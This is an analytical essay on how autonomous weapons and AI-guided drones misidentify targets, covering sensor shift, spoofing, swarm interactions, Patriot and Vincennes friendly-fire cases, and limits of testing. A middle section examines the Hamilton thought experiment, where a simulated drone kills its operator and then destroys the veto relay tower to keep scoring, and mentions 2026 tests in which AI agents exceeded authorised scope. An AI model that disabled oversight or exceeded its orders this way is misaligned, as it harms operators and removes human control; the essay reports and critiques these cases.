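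The scene test also used a smaller training set, which could account for some of the fall. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) made a cleaner comparison with the same images. A network trained only on the simple scenes scored 96.8% on fresh images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from the new scenes.

Shaya then blanked out parts of the images and found that the networks were partly recognising the ground where each vehicle had stood. With the vehicle hidden and only its surroundings visible, a network could still name the right type 63.3% of the time, as long as the training and test scenes matched. On MSTAR, an older American set of images of ten military vehicles, the figure was 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

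In new scenes these surroundings became misleading, and hiding them raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. The background probably explains only part of the collapse, because in Shaya's results a network that sees only the vehicle and the ground close to it still falls from 94.7% in familiar scenes to 30.8% in new ones. Trees and buildings are another likely cause, according to Liu and colleagues, because they can hide part of a vehicle or add echoes of their own.

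Another of Shaya's experiments is more worrying for a weapon. Military recognition software may lack reference images of some vehicles from some angles. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of all 40 types from a shallow angle, but only 30 of them from a steep angle as well. At the steep angle, the network named the ten missing types correctly only 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. A second network, trained on no steep-angle images, did better on those ten types, scoring 22.4%. A plausible explanation is that the first network had learned to treat the steep angle as a sign of the 30 types that appeared that way in its training images. It scored 69% on those 30 types at the steep angle, so a user might well think that it worked there.

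Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. The work is a single-author preprint, though its main scene-change result is close to what Liu and colleagues found. A more important limitation is that these networks had to tell 40 civilian vehicles apart. Confusing two models of car is much easier than confusing a bus with a missile launcher, so an accuracy of 22.8% does not mean that a weapon would attack the wrong thing 77% of the time. The results do show that a score near 99% in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a network will perform in unfamiliar ones.

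Cameras have similar problems, though the measurements are harder to apply to weapons. Fang and colleagues trained four car detectors on images from New Zealand, or from a public collection called DOTA, and tested them in Utah. The detectors' average precision, a measure that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, was between 50% and 71%. Adding artificial images in the style of Utah raised the scores by 4 to 23 points, which suggests that the change of place caused many of the errors.

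Camouflage changes the target's own appearance. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, found that detectors trained on bare military vehicles did substantially worse on vehicles covered with branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage. Adding camouflage to the training pictures with image-generating models raised average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for nets, but only 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles were mostly still easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart. That matters when the types include both the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2. However, the test pictures were close-ups from ground level. The KIIT-MiTA dataset has drone images of military objects, but Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple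 Visual Spectrums*, note that it leaves out many real-world conditions.

Software can check for distribution shift by comparing incoming images with the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates both whether such monitors detect the change and how long they take. The delay matters because a warning is useless once a loitering munition has dived.

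### Deception, and what a second sensor adds

An enemy can also cause distribution shift deliberately, by blocking the signals an aircraft relies on (jamming) or sending it false ones (spoofing). For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a receiver calculate that it is 500 metres east of its true position. If the aircraft then flies to a target's coordinates, it arrives 500 metres too far west and attacks whatever is there. Its image recognition might detect that the building doesn't match the target, but only if the designers included that check.

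One defence is to require two different sensors to flag an object before the aircraft attacks it. In the starting case from the table, suppose the second sensor is as good as the first. If their errors are independent, the second sensor removes 99% of the false alarms and leaves about one, so 95% of the objects that both sensors flag are real targets.

Suppose that a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from objects that also fool the second. About 11 false alarms remain, and the share of real targets drops to 64%. If half come from objects that fool both sensors, the share drops to 28%. The benefit of a second sensor therefore depends mostly on how often both sensors make the same mistakes. A metal decoy of the right size and shape can fool both a camera and a radar. Two networks trained at the same test site may have learned the same shortcuts, and two sensors that rely on the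 same satellite receiver will both look in the wrong place if the receiver gives the wrong position.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied the reverse situation, where shore defences try to pick out hostile uncrewed boats among harmless traffic. Adversarial patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera software in up to 29% of attempts, but never made the software label it harmless. Physical disguise worked better for the attacker. A disguised boat could pass both the camera check and a radar check that only tested whether a vessel was present.

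Reifschneider's remedy was to compare a boat's apparent type with how it moved. When attackers posed as pleasure boats and headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast they were closing on the defended site flagged 94–95% of them, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone. The attacks were simulated, but the harmless tracks were real recordings. Because the system raised an alarm if a boat failed either check, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of all harmless traffic and 12.3% of pleasure boats. That rule makes sense for a guard who will take a closer look, but a weapon that fired without that closer look would attack about one pleasure boat in eight. Requiring a boat to fail both checks would reduce wrongful attacks but let more hostile boats through.

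Motion does not always distinguish intruders from harmless objects, either. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Papadopoulos et al., 2026) simulated drones defending an area against intruders, and added a bird and two civilian drones that also flew inward at similar speeds. In a harder version, the intruders also looked like birds.

### Acting on old information

An aircraft that has lost its data link still has the last target position and orders it received, but both become less reliable with time. A vehicle that can drive at 40 km/h could be up to 6.7 km away after ten minutes, within an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area is about 560 square kilometres, so the aircraft has to examine four times as much ground, and probably about four times as many harmless objects, to find the same vehicle. As the table showed, the extra harmless objects reduce the share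 of alarms that are right, even if the detector works just as well.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has a similar problem. It includes homing munitions that find their target only after launch, if tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of search when it switches on. Whether anything else is there depends on how recent the information is. A column of tanks can leave a road and a convoy of refugees can arrive on it before a slow munition gets there.

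The aircraft's orders can also go out of date. Friendly troops may have captured the position, or the commander may have called off the attack. Better sensors would not reveal that the attack had been cancelled, because that information exists only at the other end of the broken communications link.

### Coding errors and interactions between machines

Ordinary programming mistakes can do as much damage as a failure of perception. Suppose a planner writes a latitude as 33 degrees 30 minutes, which is 33.5 degrees, but a program reads it as 33.30 degrees. The aircraft would then navigate correctly to a point 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometres, from the intended target.

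Aircraft with the same software also share its faults. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line, apparently because some of the code could not handle the change of date (Wood, 2023, *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*). They got home safely and engineers soon fixed the fault. The error shut systems down and did not cause an attack, but it affected all six aircraft at once, so sending several would not have protected against it.

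Harm can also occur when every part works properly. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, partly because their subsystems interact unpredictably. The Department of Defense requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Two invented examples show how this could happen among several drones.

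Suppose three drones are ordered to attack three different launchers, so that they do not waste warheads on the same one, but only two launchers are there. The first two drones select those, and the third selects the remaining object that looks most like a launcher. Each program works as designed, but the rule against duplication has led the third drone to target something that is not a launcher.

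In the second example, one vehicle in ten in the area is a launcher, and drone A gets an image that a launcher is four times as likely to produce as any other vehicle. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is about 31%. Drone A reports this to drone B, which passes the report to drone C, which sends it back to drone A. If A's software counts the report as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%, then 88% after another lap, although no drone has looked at the vehicle again. The software could avoid this by recording the original source of each report, but a swarm with drones from several manufacturers may not have a common way of doing so.

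### Doing exactly what a bad goal says

An aircraft with good information can also attack the wrong target if its goal is badly written. Scaleout's drone ranks targets with a weighted formula. Suppose another drone's designer uses a very simple one that multiplies a target's value by the probability that it was identified correctly.

Suppose the software scores each target by multiplying its value by the software's confidence in the identification. A possible launcher worth 10 points, identified with 60% confidence, scores 6. A radar vehicle worth 5 points, identified with 95% confidence, scores 4.75. The drone therefore attacks the possible launcher, despite a 40% chance that it is something else. Verification would find no fault, because the software works as designed, but the formula ignores the consequences of a mistaken identification.

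If the designer subtracts 20 points for a wrong attack, multiplied by its probability, the launcher scores 6 − 8 = −2 and the radar vehicle scores 4.75 − 1 = 3.75, so the drone now attacks the radar vehicle. But the new formula still doesn't account for anyone standing beside the vehicle. To add a term for bystanders, the designer needs a way to detect them and a number for how much they count. The designer may later discover that something else was missing, because the formula has to spell out considerations that people can mostly leave unsaid when they give orders to other people.

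In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI Test and Operations, told a more dramatic story about a bad goal. As Wood recounts it, an AI-controlled drone in a simulation had orders to destroy enemy air defences and earned points for each one it destroyed. A human operator could veto its attacks. The drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. After it was told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to send the vetoes.

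*The Guardian* reported the story on 1 June, and news outlets around the world repeated it. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton then explained that he had been describing a thought experiment. He added that "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

A made-up example shows why he thought so. Suppose a drone earns one point for each of ten radars it destroys, and the operator would veto three of the attacks. A drone that obeys scores 7, and a drone that first kills the operator scores 10. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator would lower the second score to -90, but the drone could still score 10 by destroying the tower that relays the vetoes. A penalty for ignoring a veto would not help, because no veto would reach the drone once the tower was gone. The score would have to depend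 on what the operator wanted, whether or not the drone received the veto.

The story can therefore show that this scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, but not how often a real drone would behave that way, or that any drone ever has. To do so, a drone's software would need at least some representation of how the operator or the tower affects its score, the ability to attack friendly positions, and training or planning that explores plans of this sort. A weapon like the Harpy, which simply homes in on radar signals, has no such representation and does not make such plans. A system that learns by trial and error in a detailed simulation might meet all three conditions.

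Critics of autonomous weapons said that the case still showed the need for international law to guarantee meaningful human control. Wood replied that the drone in the story was already under human control, since a person could stop each attack. That weakens the critics' example, but it also means that a veto offers little protection if blocking it would serve the software's objective and the software is able to do so.

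Wood mainly argues that the military tests weapons to find behaviour like this, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail its review. He fears that public outrage over such failures would encourage developers to hide them. He also points out that the military wants some of the same inventiveness. Two writers at the US Army War College have proposed judging future systems by whether a robot can find new ways of fighting when its equipment or organisation does not suit the task. A drone that got around its operator's veto would be using a little of this ability against its own operator. Wood is probably right that one bad result in a simulation is no reason to abandon a programme. But the result is useful only if the designers fix the goal that produced it, and in Hamilton's story they just prohibited the last thing the drone had done.

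In several tests in 2026, general-purpose AI agents exceeded the scope their testers had authorised. This is better evidence than Hamilton's story because it actually happened. Its relevance to an armed aircraft depends on the aircraft's software. A small image-recognition model connected to a steering program cannot plan to exceed its orders, so for most weapons now in use, misidentification and old information are more pressing concerns. The tests are more relevant to a weapon whose missions are planned by a large general-purpose model, as in Scout AI's demonstration. Such a model could treat a limit in its orders as an obstacle to the mission, or misinterpret the scope of those orders.

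The agents in the tests, however, worked on computers, where they had a huge range of possible actions, while a drone's planner may be able to do little more than set waypoints and assign targets. That leaves the planner fewer ways to exceed its orders, although it could still assign the wrong target. A more informative test would run the same planning models through many simulated missions in which choosing a forbidden target would help them succeed, and count how often they do so.

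## What do past failures of automated weapons show?

There is almost no public record of accidents involving armed unmanned aircraft that choose their own targets, because these aircraft are new and the armed forces that use them have little reason to publish their mistakes. The best-documented failures of automated weapons come from ground- and ship-based air defence. American Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

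These weapons followed rules that engineers wrote, so the cases don't provide an error rate for the image-recognition networks in newer drones. But they show how a wrong identification leads to a launch, in far more detail than any public account of a drone strike.

### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar to track objects in the air and software to classify them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify.

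In 2003, the Patriot batteries' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of the Tornado's loss. It summarises an inquiry whose board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend from about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their display, coming straight at them, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

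Their one quick way to check was *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft. A friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

Either of two IFF channels might have saved them:

- *Mode 4* is encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A reply on this channel would have prevented the engagement.
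- *Mode 1* is unencrypted, and all coalition aircraft used it. Nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to get. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic around them.

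FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* puts the time from the classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes, longer than the one minute the crew had to decide.

US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed about the transponder and the rules, but also criticised the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and the planning of air routes. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single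 cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

The British explanation is more useful, because missing IFF replies were a known problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) likewise reported too few positive identifications of aircraft in past tests. A weapon that counts a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile will eventually encounter a friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed.

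According to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. Some retellings have the machine firing by itself. In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, Heather Roff says that a screen warned the operators that the system would fire unless they acted, and that they did not act. The inquiry had more direct evidence, and its account means that a rule requiring human approval would not have been enough to save the aircraft. The crew may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but they also had very little to check it against.

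### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, after the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted to check each target a second time.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that radar interference had produced a false track. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or did not know, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found an F/A-18 returning to its carrier instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

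Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from this account. In the summary, one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and informed the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also identified the jet as a missile, aimed at the troops the battery was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

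The accounts may agree about the order. With the batteries in automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire, so the summary may have described it as an order to fire. The accounts still disagree about whether the radars were tracking the jet or nothing at all, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. If the summary is right, the batteries' agreement was weak evidence, because they had the same kind of equipment and the command centre had already accepted one wrong report when the second arrived.

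### Did Patriot do what its designers intended?

In the Tornado's case, the software probably met its specification. It compared a flight path with a stored list of criteria, found a match and displayed the corresponding symbol. The British board criticized the criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Engineers would call this a failure of validation, because the software correctly applied criteria that were wrong for that war.

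Broad criteria can be reasonable, because a battery using narrow ones might miss an unfamiliar missile, and its crew could die. How broad they should be depends partly on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the war, against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Adding the two friendly jets makes 11 engagements, so 18% of them were mistakes. Yet Patriot destroyed only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of its engagements. (Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500.)

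The board reached a similar conclusion without doing the calculation. It wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training that taught operators to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, better identification equipment, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The F/A-18 case is harder to classify. If Hawley is right about the false track, the system failed at the basic task of reporting what was in the air. But the battery launched as designed, because it was in automatic mode with a target and a ready launcher. The controls were partly at fault, because they gave the officer no clear way to order the crew to ready the launchers but hold fire. Hawley complains that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Commanders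 had created one such chance by using the launcher setting to prevent firing, but a single short order was enough to undo it.

People in that war also misidentified targets without relying on Patriot. The Defense Science Board describes a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the battery appeared to be an enemy missile site.

### Iran Air 655

The *Vincennes* is the best-known case of people getting the answer wrong while the machine had most of it right. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran used for both civilian and military flights. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), reconstructed the next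 seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Times are in GMT, and distances in nautical miles:

- *06:47*: The ship's Aegis combat system detects the airliner 47 miles away.
- *06:50*: An IFF operator's display briefly shows a military code that the crew associate with Iranian F-14 fighters. Word of an F-14 spreads through the control room.
- *06:51*: With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns back. The aircraft has not answered radio warnings.
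- *06:52*: The aircraft reaches 20 miles, climbing through 10,000 feet. Captain Will Rogers holds his fire, partly because his crew detect no radar signals from it.
- *06:53*: A crew member starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire.
- *06:54*: Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight miles from the ship. All 290 people on board die.

The tapes showed that the airliner had been climbing since take-off and had stayed inside its air corridor. The crew member's own console would have shown it climbing while he reported that it was descending. The ship's chief air-defence adviser passed the reports to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. Medical officers who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced they are under attack rejects information that does not fit.

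Reviewers disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive on its own. He argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, because it was closing at five or six miles a minute, had come from a military airfield and was ignoring warnings.

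If Crowe was right, taking people out of the decision might not have saved the airliner. Software that read the altitude correctly might still have fired under a rule such as "engage an unidentified aircraft that approaches within ten miles and ignores warnings". Aegis could not have determined by itself whether the aircraft was an airliner, and its designers never claimed that it could identify types of aircraft.

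The equipment also made it easier for the crew to make mistakes. The IFF operator had aimed his equipment at a range covering Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as the plane flew away, so it may have picked up the military code from another aircraft, perhaps one on the ground. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe said Aegis had performed as designed, but he recommended changing the displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would do so.

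The investigation also corrected the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's initial statement that the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 mph. Without the tapes, the only evidence of what the crew saw would have been the memories of people convinced they had seen an attack.

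### The evidence from AI-guided drones

Nobody has published a comparable record for a drone that chose its own target. The best-known possible case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone in a disputed 2021 United Nations report on Libya. The report named it as an example of the autonomous weapons involved and stated that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Some journalists presented the Libyan case as the first time a drone had hunted people on its own.

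The experts' wording does not establish that. The weapon's programming shows what it could do, but not which mode it was in or whether it killed anyone. Its reported targets were also the ones its users wanted to hit, so even a fully autonomous strike on them would not have been an unintended engagement. The case is relevant to whether militaries have already used autonomous weapons, but it provides almost no evidence of how reliable those weapons are.

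For 2025 and 2026, there still seems to be no public case that establishes an attack on the wrong target because of a drone's AI. Such a case would need evidence of three things: that the drone hit something its users did not mean to hit, that software chose the target, and that the software's choice caused the error rather than, say, old coordinates. The public evidence falls well short:

- The Ukrainian intelligence on Russia's V2U does not document a particular mistaken strike.
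- The public accounts of Operation Spiderweb do not identify an aircraft or building that a drone attacked by mistake.
- The drones in the Swedish and Californian demonstrations hit their test targets.

A shootdown over Kuwait in March 2026 shows how easily people can blame a machine too soon. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. Early reports pointed to surface-to-air missiles, and New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons. But The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles from an F/A-18. The military was still investigating at the time, so this account was provisional too.

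The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that AI-guided drones rarely make such mistakes. A loitering munition usually destroys itself and any data it recorded on board. Investigators on the ground can't easily tell whether software mistook a van for a launcher or an operator hit the van carelessly or on purpose. The side that launched the drone may be the only one that can tell, and it may not know either if jamming had cut its link to the drone.

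### Were the accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these technologies, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw (*interactive complexity*), and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (*tight coupling*). He called these accidents *normal* because they are built into the system, not because they are common.

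Researchers who study *high-reliability organisations* are more optimistic. They point to organisations that run dangerous, complex systems with few disasters, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Hawley, drawing on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, attributes their record to a habit of wariness, in which people keep looking for small errors before these grow into large ones. Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), credits Scott Sagan with first applying both theories to military accidents, in his work on nuclear command and control.

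The F/A-18 shootdown is good evidence for Perrow. After losing the Tornado, commanders took a reasonable precaution. Eleven days later, by Hawley's account, that precaution combined with automatic mode and a false track, so an order to prepare led to a launch. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers also tried to make mistakes less likely by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him. Crist concluded that the inexperienced officer who took over the old post weakened the team and removed a check on its reports.

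The Tornado fits the theory less well. Several faults had to coincide, but most were familiar, and fixing any one of a few of them might have prevented the accident. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. The board thought a delay probably would have too, because as the Tornado's flight path changed, its track would have stopped looking like a missile's. Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is Hawley's account of praise for his own paper, and a warning about trusting automation is much less specific than a prediction of either accident. Still, a high-reliability organisation would presumably have acted on such warnings and on the poor IFF results from exercises.

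Hawley uses both theories. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents and says that Patriot units were not, and still are not, high-reliability organisations. The two claims are consistent if good organisations can make such accidents rarer without eliminating them. But the theories are then hard to test, because a believer in either can explain almost any accident afterwards. A fair test would compare units with different training and habits in similar traffic. The war did not provide one, because after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, and they launched nothing more.

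Later tests have not settled the question either. Hawley says the Army changed its training and procedures, but similar errors still occur in trials when events depart from the script, as a follower of Perrow would expect. But Hawley also says the Army did not substantially lengthen training or keep operators in the job long enough to become experts, so it never fully tried the high-reliability remedy.

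Ding looks for causes earlier, in how militaries buy and develop software. Feedback that operators can give only during final testing comes too late to change the basic design, so the weapon may enter service with confusing controls and hidden faults. Patriot's inherited automatic mode and the *Vincennes*'s displays both fit this explanation. If it is right, militaries could help prevent such failures by having operators try early versions of the software while engineers can still change it, which is a more practical remedy than either of the older theories suggests.

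The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews had to decide within about a minute because they thought they were about to be attacked. An unmanned aircraft sent against a ground target has nobody on board to protect. Its designers can therefore loosen Perrow's tight coupling by having it circle for another look, or accept its loss, rather than attack on doubtful evidence. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft defending a crewed fighter from a missile would have much less time to wait.

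## Can testing show that the aircraft will behave as intended?

Many exercises before 2003 showed that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment performed badly, but the batteries went to war with it anyway. When a weapon passes its tests, the result is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be dependable or the trials may never have included the situation in which it would fail.

### From code to live missiles

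Testers usually begin with cheap trials in artificial conditions and work towards expensive ones in realistic conditions. For an armed aircraft, there are roughly six stages:

1. *Software checks.* Engineers review the code and run each part of it on inputs with known answers. They should catch simple mistakes here, such as a program that reads 33 degrees 30 minutes as 33.30 degrees.
2. *Simulation.* The software flies a simulated aircraft through simulated missions. Testers can run thousands of these and look for bad decisions, but only in situations that the simulator can produce.
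3. *Hardware in the loop.* The software runs on the aircraft's own computer, which exchanges signals with a simulator. This can reveal, for example, that the program takes 80 milliseconds to respond when the controls need an answer every 50.
4. *Flight against simulated opponents.* The aircraft is real, but the enemy exists only as data. Engineers learn whether they modelled the aircraft's motion correctly, without risking a collision.
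5. *Inert weapons.* The aircraft carries, and later releases, weapons with no live warhead. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*, the Air Force's chief of staff lists "safe separation" among the things such tests check, meaning that the weapon leaves without hitting the aircraft.
6. *Live weapons.* The aircraft fires at a physical target. Only this stage covers everything from the sensor to the explosion, and each trial uses up a missile.

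In practice, these stages overlap. In July 2026, the YFQ-44A launched an inert missile at a digital target. Between the captive-carry flights and that launch, the U.S. Air Force used a simulated environment to check that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

More realistic tests are run fewer times, so most of the evidence about an aircraft's decisions comes from the least realistic ones. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company's software fights millions of simulated dogfights a day, while a missile test may consist of a single shot.

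### How much a clean record proves

If each trial of an aircraft has the same unknown probability *p* of producing a wrong attack, and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An aircraft that attacks wrongly on one mission in 100 would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of completing 300 trials without one.

To find what a clean record can rule out, testers can look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

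(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the 1 in 100 claim.

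The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that. The difference matters for a large fleet. If 150 aircraft each flew one mission a day, a rate of 1 wrong attack per 100 missions would mean a wrong attack on most days, while a rate of 1 per 10,000 would mean one about every 67 days.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic argument about how little testing can prove. They considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as flight control software. Engineers traditionally want such a program to have between a one in ten million and a one in a billion chance of failing during a flight of one to ten hours. If the chance is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run the program for about 10 billion hours, on average,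 to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

Testers can't avoid this problem by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes. But testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs, because each successive bug causes failures less often than the one before.

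Another apparent shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote, but this helps only if they rarely fail on the same input. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than if the versions had failed independently. Two sensors have a similar problem if the same decoy can fool both.

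Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or stop trying to demonstrate the higher ones by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

A modest standard of reliability might be acceptable for choosing targets, such as a wrong-attack rate below 1 in 10,000. To show that an aircraft meets it, a military would need 30,000 missions without a wrong attack, which would take more than eight years at ten test flights a day. If each mission lasted ten minutes, 100 computers could simulate them all in real time in about two days.

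Butler and Finelli's calculations allow for something like this. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach even the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. Target selection resembles such a slow system in that it may happen only once per mission, but the choice can depend on thousands of camera frames, and Butler and Finelli point out that slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Someone also has to establish whether each answer was right. Still, the number of trials needed does not rule out showing a rate of 1 in 10,000. It is harder to show that a simulated mission is a fair substitute for a real one.

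### Updates, rare situations and enemies

The 3/*n* bound assumes that every trial tests the same software and that the trials are a random sample of the missions the aircraft will fly. Both assumptions are doubtful for an armed aircraft.

Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier trials, because those trials tested a different version of the program. A team that flies ten trials a day and updates its software every two weeks will never have more than 140 trials of one version. Even if none fails, that is only enough to support a failure rate below about 2%. Engineers can reasonably keep some of the old evidence if they can show that a change affects only, say, the fuel gauge. They can't easily show this for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter every part of it slightly.

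Rare situations get too few trials. If one test flight in 20 has two emitters, as in the earlier radar example, a programme of 300 flights would include only about 15 with two emitters. Even if all 15 went well, the upper bound on the failure rate with two emitters would be about 18%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 6,000 flights, unless the testers deliberately set up two emitters more often.

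Repetition can also make a sample look larger than it is. If testers fly 300 sorties past the same decoy on the same range, they learn a lot about that decoy but may learn little about others. Running a simulation 300 times with identical inputs may provide no more information than running it once.

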